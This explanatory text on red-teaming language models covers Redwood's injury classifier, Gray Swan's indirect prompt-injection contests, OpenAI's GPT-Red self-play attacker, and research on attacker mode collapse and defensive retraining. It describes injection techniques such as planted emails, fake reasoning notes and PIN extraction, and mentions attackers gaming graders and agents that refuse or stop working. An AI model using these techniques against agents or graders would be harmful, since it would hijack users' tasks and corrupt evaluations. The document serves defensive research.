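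People and models also found different failures. Human attackers asked offensive questions 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement learning methods and 2.3% for plain sampling. Plain sampling therefore mostly tested how the chatbot answers inoffensive questions, which a person trying to provoke it may not think to ask.

A tester can search for another kind of failure by changing the prompt, usually after a few minutes of trial and error. Perez and colleagues did this to find cases where the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own. However, a language model rarely writes questions to which it assigns low probability, and any failure that the classifier misses goes unnoticed. If none of the sampled questions causes a failure, that is evidence only about questions of the kind sampled.

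### Rewriting known prompts and adjusting tokens

A search can also start from prompts that have already caused failures and vary their wording. This takes little work, but the new prompts tend to exploit much the same weakness as the originals.

Token search instead uses signals from inside the model, such as gradients or output probabilities, to suggest replacement tokens. Because the suggestions are unreliable, the program runs the model on many of them and keeps the ones that help. A single step can take one gradient pass and many ordinary passes. Perez and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need access to the model's parameters and that produced questions users might really ask. Gradient-based searches can return meaningless strings, and training on these may teach a model little more than to reject similar strings.

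*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that make language models break their rules, measured the cost of 13 automated methods on Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Dividing each method's average cost per goal by its success rate on that model gives a rough cost per success. The table lists these figures alongside those for sampling and human attackers, but the targets differ too much for a strict ranking.

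| Search | Target | Cost per failure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People writing unaided (Ziegler and colleagues) | Classifier that detects injuries in stories | 20 minutes | Failures outside the writers' usual tactics |
| People with a rewriting tool (Ziegler and colleagues) | The same classifier | 13 minutes | Blatant failures, if borderline ones count equally |
| Sampling from a language model (Perez and colleagues) | Gopher chatbot | 27 questions and replies | Failures on unusual questions |
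| Sampling after reinforcement learning (Perez and colleagues) | Gopher chatbot | Under 3 questions and replies, plus the training | Failures unlike the pattern it has settled on |
| One fixed template (Xu and colleagues) | Llama 3 | About 1,500 tokens | Everything the template doesn't exploit |
| Varying known prompts (Xu and colleagues) | Llama 3 | About 69,000 tokens | Weaknesses that no known prompt exploits |
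| Token search (Xu and colleagues) | Llama 3 | About 458,000 tokens | Failures that natural wording would cause |

The fixed template uses nearly 300 times fewer resources per success than token search, but it produces the same pattern every time. Xu and colleagues complain that most existing attacks reuse fixed patterns, which limits how thoroughly they can test a model.

The ranking also changes with the target model. Token search succeeded on 97% of goals against Llama 3, but on none against o1-mini, an OpenAI model whose parameters are not public. The template worked against o1-mini 33% of the time. All the models compared date from 2023 to 2025, and the ranking may differ again for newer ones.

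### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to eliminate one kind of failure by using human attackers. Christiano, who had argued for adversarial training against catastrophic failures, proposed the project, and Ziegler and colleagues described it in their 2022 paper. The system was given three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth that introduced no injury to any character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because people can recognise them without special training, although no simple program can.

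A language model trained on fan fiction wrote candidate sentences. A classifier with 304 million parameters then scored how likely each one was to introduce an injury. The system discarded any candidate that scored above a threshold and tried another. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but did not score above the threshold. Only the classifier received adversarial training.

Redwood first trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets, each with a story excerpt and a continuation. About 10% contained a new injury. Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one Redwood trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

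1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it was injurious. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the handwritten snippets. Redwood kept only paraphrases that the classifier still accepted, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients. Clicking on a token brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

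Many of the snippets that seemed to expose failures contained no injury. Other people labelled the snippets and found injuries in 46% of the handwritten ones, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of those written with the tool. Paraphrasing roughly 690 snippets with confirmed injuries produced about 2,600 more without any further writing, but people had to label nearly five paraphrases for each one they confirmed.

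To set the threshold, Redwood asked contractors to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. It chose the strictest threshold at which the filtered sentences were still likely to win at least 48% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. This threshold was about 0.002, far below the 0.05 that attackers had to beat, and it made the classifier reject more than half of the sentences that the story-writing model proposed.

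The classifiers missed very few injuries on ordinary inputs. Redwood collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The final classifier missed two of these, as did the original, which had no adversarial training. One intermediate version missed three. The strict threshold probably accounts for most of this reliability, since it also discarded about a quarter of harmless snippets. That loss is acceptable in fiction, where another sentence will usually do, but it might not be in other tasks.

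Random sampling would find a failure about once in 50,000 snippets. Using a somewhat higher failure rate, Redwood estimated that finding one this way would cost about $10,000 in labelling, compared with about $8 for a contractor with the tool. This comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because contractors without it also find failures far faster than random sampling does. In a direct test against the original classifier, the tool reduced the average time contractors took to find a failure only from 20 minutes to 13.

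Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, both with and without the tool. A contractor needed 44 minutes (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes) to find one in the final classifier without the tool, and 26 minutes with it.

The final classifier also resisted most attacks that had fooled earlier versions. Attacks that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the remaining failures had been there from the start. These failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst snippet that fooled the original classifier mentioned a lost hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

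### Criticism and Redwood's later assessment

One critic of Redwood's announcement argued that doubling the search time hardly counted as a gain in robustness. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, so that an unaided person could not find a failure, and he suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Starting from 26 minutes, the search time would have to double about eleven more times to reach 1,000 hours. One of the researchers said that he too had hoped for more, and that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence.

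Nate Thomas, another co-author of the paper, later defended the classifier by comparing it with a sentiment model from Dynabench, a Meta project in which people write examples to fool models. He had found the sentiment model substantially less robust. However, it was the only Dynabench model he had tried, and doing better than one other classifier is a much lower standard than Redwood had set itself.

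By September 2022, Redwood's view had become closer to the critic's. Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the original announcement had been too positive and the project had fallen well short of its aim. Adversarial training hadn't lowered the failure rate on random samples or removed blatant failures. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the sentence a 0.1% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

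Ziegler blamed several choices in the project. Redwood had asked contractors to write injurious snippets that scored as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. Many contractors also found a simple trick and repeated it, while Redwood updated the target classifier only once during the round with the tool. More frequent updates could have stopped each trick from working and forced the contractors to look for others.

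He also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. In that case, a contractor using the same tool would need more time, but someone using a different attack might find failures as easily as before. The classifier also hadn't learned the examples thoroughly. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of snippets written with the tool as harmless, although most of them were injurious.

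The task was also an imperfect model of catastrophic failure. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. But the catastrophes that most worried Redwood would require a capable system to do something difficult. Ziegler thought a better experiment would count only vividly described injuries and train the story-writing model itself, so that producing a failure required some skill. He saw the project as evidence that robustness isn't easy to achieve, but not as proof that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have given a better result.

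### Contests for attacks on agents

Human attackers need more time to find failures as models improve. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) tested models of three sizes and found that, among those trained on human feedback, larger models were harder for people to attack successfully. Developers now also sponsor public contests in which many people attack the same models at once.

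*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and covered 13 models. Its 41 scenarios involved agents that called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker could write one part of something the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and the planted message has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

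In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored its final reply. Attackers could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about one in 31) succeeded. The prize money came to less than $5 per success, but that figure leaves out the participants' time, which was worth more than the prizes.

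Attackers succeeded against every model. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts (about 1 in 200) against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about 1 in 12) against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main results cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers excluded four from a trial round. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 and against Opus in 13. The models' ability explained little of the difference, since the correlation between success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant.

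For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. In Christiano's example, by contrast, each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last. But many of the contest's successes relied on the same weakness. One participant submitted 63 successful attacks with almost the same text, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The steady growth in successes therefore doesn't show that attackers kept finding new kinds of failure.

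Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who collects attacks on a weak model because they are easier to find may therefore learn little about a strong one.

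The success rates don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Contestants could read the whole conversation before their message and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker usually wouldn't have. The organisers also asked for the filters that some companies place around their models to be switched off. But each attacker had only one message per attempt and couldn't adapt it as the agent responded. Chance also affected the results, because a successful attack often failed when the researchers reran it on the same model.

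Prizes and scoring rules also affect which failures people look for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with ten models and five defences. The contest offered $200 per challenge for the shortest successful prompt, and anyone who found a shorter one could take the prize. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The results therefore probably underrepresent harmful attacks that are long or that stop the agent from completing the user's task.

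Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on 20 October 2026. The first contest since then offers $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times as much as the one Dziemian and colleagues studied, and again concerns instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor it, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. The attacks take place in simulated environments, which the company monitors for agents trying to get out. A person must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving.

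Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that when the platform opened in 2024, skilled attackers could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The most successful attacker was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to the platform, and invites the best performers to join its paid testing.

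## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Human attackers can't write attacks fast enough for large-scale training. A model that keeps training on one of their small collections learns to resist those attacks but stays vulnerable to new ones. Several developers therefore train a language model, the attacker, to search for inputs on which another model, the defender, fails. The defender trains on the inputs the attacker finds. In self-play, both train at the same time, so each has to keep adapting to the other.

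OpenAI used self-play to build GPT-Red, the largest published example of this method. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it does for reinforcement learning on a production model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker that looked for weaknesses in a single product, the browser agent Atlas.

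GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. Most of the training tasks involve indirect injections, which are placed in a web page, email or file that an agent reads. In a direct injection, a user writes a message to try to override the developer's instructions.

### One round of self-play

Each round of GPT-Red's training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as making slides from downloaded reports, and one of several defenders to carry it out.
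2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of one tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. The program discards these trial runs and keeps only the version that the attacker finally submits.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
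5. The program puts the attack in its place and resumes the defender's run from that point.
6. It rewards the attacker for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. It updates both models so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely.

Most tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training for agents, and OpenAI adds a place for the attack to each of these. The defender therefore learns to resist attacks during the kinds of work it will do for users, and the supply of tasks grows as OpenAI adds new ones to its ordinary training.

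The attacker may change only one tool response or a small set of unimportant files, because training on impossible attacks would waste effort. For example, someone who controls a web page can alter its text but not the search tool that found it. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the text it is replacing. It sometimes also receives the defender's whole run and token probabilities, which few outside attackers could obtain.

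Programs and language models check these limits, along with the format and length of the attack. When the goal is to obtain harmful text, the checks reject conversations in which the attacker supplies the text and only asks for a translation. This excludes the kind of empty success that Rando and colleagues criticised. Attackers still find faults in the grading. In one example, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguities.

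### Repeated queries and several opponents

If an attacker makes $N$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, at least one works with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, but the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to work than the first. An attacker that reads each result can keep what worked and change the rest.

In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a defender had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, and GPT-Red found the PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possibilities. Fourteen truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any of the 10,000 possible PINs, while independent random guesses would take 10,000 tries on average.

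The researchers had a fixed attacker make the same number of queries either independently or in sequence. The attacker broke the defender on more tasks when it made its queries in sequence, especially when it could make many of them. Training adds to this advantage, because GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of trial runs.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because an attack that beat the only opponent kept earning the full reward and the attacker gained nothing by looking for another. A single attack is less likely to work on several defenders with different strengths. The researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many attacks that worked on one defender failed on others, which suggests that the attacker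 had learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses.

The defenders also have to keep learning. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at breaking the model it had trained against. In self-play, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new technique and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker had not simply forgotten old techniques. Defenders trained through self-play became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, with or without trial runs.

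There is a theoretical argument for self-play as well. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both roles and write the game as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right]$$

where $\pi_A$ is the attacker, $\pi_D$ is the defender, and $r$ is a score for the prompt $y_A$ and the response $y_D$. Unsafe responses score below zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at this point the defender responds safely to every prompt.

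The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average below zero. That would improve the attacker's result, which is impossible at equilibrium.

However, real training may never reach an equilibrium, as Balcan and colleagues showed for a much simpler game. "Safe" here only means that the scoring model rates a response as safe, so the guarantee doesn't rule out harmful responses that the scoring model misses. A model that refuses every request would also satisfy the theorem, but it would be useless.

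### How OpenAI tested the attacker and GPT-5.6

OpenAI first compared GPT-Red with human attackers, using an internal copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest and GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and humans did in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper.

The 13% figure for humans probably reflects how often individual attacks worked, not the share of scenarios that the contestants broke between them. In the original contest, they broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios. GPT-5.5 roughly matched that 13% rate by writing a single attack with no trial runs, and did much better once it could test and revise. GPT-Red did better still, so both the trial runs and the training helped. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would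 not try.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked an agent that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. It measured how often the attacks worked over several trials on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the entire domain of agentic coding. The main results for prompt injection were:

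| Test of GPT-5.6 | Difference from its training | Success rate of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks | Just over 50% to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest scenarios | Different scenarios, same attacker | Over 96% |
| Replayed attacks from the contest | People wrote the attacks | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

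OpenAI's announcement also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Its failure rates on the held-out tests were much higher, from 11% to almost half. Some of those failures may be grading errors, since noisy labels keep any model from a perfect score on some tests. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* gives OpenAI's figures for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. More than 90% worked on GPT-5, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

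The clearest improvement was against a technique that GPT-Red found during training. The attack imitates the defender's reasoning notes, so the defender treats planted text as a conclusion it has already reached. Resistance to these attacks rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. An outside team found a very similar technique at around the same time, so an attacker without GPT-Red could have used it against models that had not trained on it.

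These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 became harder for GPT-Red to break, but weaker evidence that it became harder for other attackers to break. GPT-Red wrote the training attacks and most of the test attacks. People wrote the contest attacks, but they wrote them for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran all the tests itself and keeps GPT-Red internal, so outside researchers can't repeat them. The prompt injection tests also don't cover unauthorised actions that an agent takes without a planted instruction.

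MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a conversation with the target, and not yet very good at using images. People still find attacks that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these and asks it to produce every variation. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at CSET, told the magazine that the results looked "very promising" but that human expertise would remain important.

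### When more attacks give a weaker defence

An attacker that finds more successful attacks doesn't necessarily provide better training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published tools that train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Both attacked the same models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

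The researchers retrained separate copies of the model on each collection, then tested them on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of everyday agent tasks. They used three attacks that the models had not trained on. One used fixed text, while the other two rewrote their injections up to about 250 times per task. For each retrained model, the table shows the share of tasks on which the agent followed the attacker's instructions under the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own attacker.

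| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised examples | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised examples | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But with 40 tasks, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and in three rows RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two tasks. Most of the evidence comes from the first row, where Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the two models were equally robust and the results independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

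The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable. He and colleagues chose tasks where simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B, because testing every task with hundreds of attempts would have taken too much computation. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would work on ordinary tasks. The study shows that a developer can't judge a collection of attacks by its size alone, but it doesn't establish that larger collections generally do harm.

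### Mode collapse

He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to mode collapse, in which an attacker model settles on a few techniques and repeats them in new wording. Perez and colleagues saw a simple case in 2022, when most of their attacker's questions came to include the word "invisible".

The usual reward makes this likely. As *PISmith* (2026) sets out, an attack earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Both tools use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the attacker write several attacks for the same task and compares each one with the group:

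$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attack $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attacks with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. These values don't depend on whether the successes used four different techniques or one technique four times. A technique that works slightly more often becomes more common, then supplies more of the successes in the next round.

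Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, examined this loop step by step, measuring how much an attacker's attacks on the same request differed from one another, compared with those of the untrained attacker. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 50% of its original variety against a fixed defender and 89% against a defender that was also learning. Variety continued to fall after that, so updating the defender delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

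Tava also found that, from the start, successful attacks were less varied than the full set. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures. Very large updates and the random selection of training examples had little effect. This suggests that the reward is the main cause, but Tava ran each version of the experiment only once and didn't test a different reward.

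Other studies also suggest that self-play helps keep attacks varied but may not be enough. Liu and colleagues found that it produced attacks 17.8% more diverse than training against a fixed defender, where the attacker drifted towards a few themes such as disinformation campaigns. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) alternated between training the attacker and the defender, using several separate rewards, but the variety of attacks still collapsed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that RL-Hammer's attacks on a Qwen3-4B model concentrated on two templates.

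### Rewarding new techniques

Rewarding variety is the obvious remedy, but the attacker can satisfy a poor measure of variety without finding anything new. RL-Hammer can reward differences in wording, and its developers reported that the attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Rewarding novelty alone doesn't work either. OpenAI has noted that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that fail. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its attempt to reward both variety and success.

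PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead of new wording. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduces these descriptions to a dictionary of 32 basic techniques. One technique is to pretend the user's task is already finished. Another is to disguise the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

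When the attacker produces a new attack, another language model grades how fully the known techniques explain it, giving a score $E$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}}=s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that the dictionary explains almost completely, with $E=0.9$, earns only 0.1. One with $E=0.2$ earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense.

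The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. Otherwise, the attacker could find one technique missing from the dictionary and repeat it for the rest of training. Each rebuild keeps the old techniques, because the attacker could return to any that were removed. PIPETTE trains its attacker against a fixed defender, so the changing dictionary supplies some of the pressure to find new techniques that a changing defender supplies in self-play.

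To test the idea, He and colleagues measured how well the techniques in each collection explained attacks from a different source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped rising early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Models trained on PIPETTE's attacks also had the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so its advantage could come partly from having more of them. The researchers haven't checked the grading model against human judgments, so the 0.60 may not match what a person would count as a distinct technique.

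A defender has a similar problem, because it may forget how to resist old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. *DACE* (2026) therefore keeps a pool of earlier attacks and mixes them into the defender's training. It also rewards the attacker for using a wider range of strategies.

### Retraining without teaching the model to give up

A developer can use the collected attacks in two main ways. In supervised training, the agent first completes a task with no attack present. The program then adds an attack to the data and trains the agent to take the same actions as before. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts on the attacked task itself and receives a reward for the outcome. He and colleagues used

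$$r_{\text{def}}=u\,(1-a)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task, and $a$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent earns a reward only when it does its own job and ignores the attack.

Supervised training gave fewer hijacked tasks in every setting, but the models also became less useful. The researchers ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack in them and counted how many each model completed:

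| Model and training attacks | Before retraining | Supervised examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 61.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 40.2% | 29.9% | 35.1% |

Part of the apparent robustness may come from agents that stop working when they see suspicious data. Such an agent can't send a password to an attacker, but it can't finish many of its user's tasks either. Stopping can't explain all of the robustness, since Qwen3-4B with supervised training on PIPETTE's attacks was hijacked least and lost only about three percentage points on ordinary tasks.

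For chatbots, the corresponding side effect is over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues had the attacker also rewrite harmless requests to look dangerous. The attacker wins if the defender refuses one of these, so a defender that refused everything would lose many rounds. Training only on the game could still make ordinary conversation worse, so the researchers mixed in examples of the model's own normal responses.

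Training on ordinary tasks serves the same purpose for agents, because it penalises a model that has learned to stop whenever it reads outside data. These tasks make up a quarter of the defender's reinforcement learning in PIPETTE's full method. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks alongside a wide range of normal work. It says its tests of capability and over-refusal found no loss, but it has published no figures for them.

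A single reward at the end also gives the agent little guidance. An agent that follows the attacker and one that abandons its task both score zero, although they need opposite corrections. PIPETTE adds a reward for each token, based on how likely the model would be to write it if told to ignore the planted text, compared with if told to obey it. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the logarithm of their ratio is about 1.8 and training makes the token more likely; if they are reversed, training makes it less likely. The full method also trains the agent to check for planted instructions before it acts, and to confirm that each planned action serves the user's task.

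He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B. With only the outcome reward, the success rate of a fixed attack fell from 46.2% to 3.6%, but the model completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks than before. Adding the checks reduced it to 2.4%. Adding the reward for each token reduced it to 1.4%, and the model completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.9% before any retraining. That difference is only three tasks out of 97, so it shows that the method avoided a large loss, but not that it improved the model.

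A developer also needs to measure task completion under attack. PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious data before the agent reads it, cut the same attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the agent then completed only 16% of its users' tasks, compared with 58% for the model trained with PIPETTE. Task completion alone can also mislead, because an agent can finish the user's work and carry out the attacker's instructions in the same run.

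PIPETTE's training made the models fairly resistant to attackers who could keep rewriting their injections. On the 40 vulnerable tasks, the stronger of two such attacks hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 92.5% of the time before the training and 10% afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 97.5% to 90%. Both attacks used a small model with 4 billion parameters to write the injections, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often. He and colleagues also searched for training attacks only once, against the original model, so the training couldn't correct any weakness that first appeared in the retrained model.

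## Why a smaller set of situations makes the search cheaper

The network correctly handles most of the inputs that a search tries, so removing inputs from the allowed set may save compute. The saving depends on how the search works. The same reduction can cut the compute for one search by a factor of a hundred and leave another unchanged.

### Testing every input or a random sample

The simplest search tests every input in the allowed set. A set of $N$ inputs takes $N$ tests, so at ten tests per second, a million inputs take about 28 hours. At the end, the tester has a complete list of failures or knows that there are none. This result is only final if the failure test is always correct and the network always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that picks its words partly at random doesn't meet the second condition.

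Each random sample finds a failure with probability $p$, the failure density, which is the share of the allowed set on which the network fails. The first failure therefore takes $1/p$ tries on average, whatever the size of the set. Finding a failure takes about 1,000 tries both in a set of a thousand inputs with one failure and in a set of a trillion inputs with a billion failures.

Suppose the tester makes $n$ random tries and finds nothing. If the failure density were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives

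$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tries without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure density is below about $3/n$. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up. After 3,000 such tries, the network probably fails on fewer than one input in 1,000.

The bound never reaches zero. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million inputs takes three million tries without a failure, and even then a service with ten million requests a day could fail almost ten times a day. The tries must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a low failure density is weak evidence that the system will withstand a directed search. Redwood's final injury classifier failed on about one random snippet in 50,000, yet contractors with the rewriting tool found a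 failure in 26 minutes.

### When removing inputs helps

A hypothetical system can receive a million inputs and fails on 100 of them. The table compares several ways to shrink the set of possible inputs. The figures in the last column are for a random search that may draw the same input twice.

| Allowed set | Inputs | Failures | Tests to check them all | Average random tries to find a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
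| Original | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Mostly risky inputs kept | 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 200 |
| One input in 100 kept, at random | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mostly safe inputs kept | 100,000 | 2 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| No failing inputs kept | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | None to find |

Suppose a set of $N$ inputs contains $k$ failures, and we cut it to $N'$ inputs with $k'$ failures. Testing every input always takes fewer tests after the cut, but random sampling finds a failure faster only if $k'/N'$ is greater than $k/N$. For example, if the cut removes 90% of the inputs and 98% of the failures, the set is ten times smaller, but a random search takes five times as long on average to find a failure.

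A tester who wants every failure gains more from a smaller set. Finding all $k$ failures by random drawing takes $N(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k)$ draws on average, since the last one comes up only once in $N$ draws. That is about 5.2 million draws for the original set and 10,000 for the random cut, although both have the same failure density. Adversarial training usually falls between these cases, because training on one failure often corrects similar ones that the search never found.

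A smaller set of situations can reduce the number of tests the defender needs to find a failure, and it can leave the attacker fewer failures to find. Either effect can occur without the other. If a developer tests only the 10,000 risky inputs while the deployed system still accepts the full million, the developer needs 50 times fewer tests to find each failure. The attacker still has just as many failures to find until the developer fixes the ones those tests reveal, and the 50 failures outside the tested set may remain even then.

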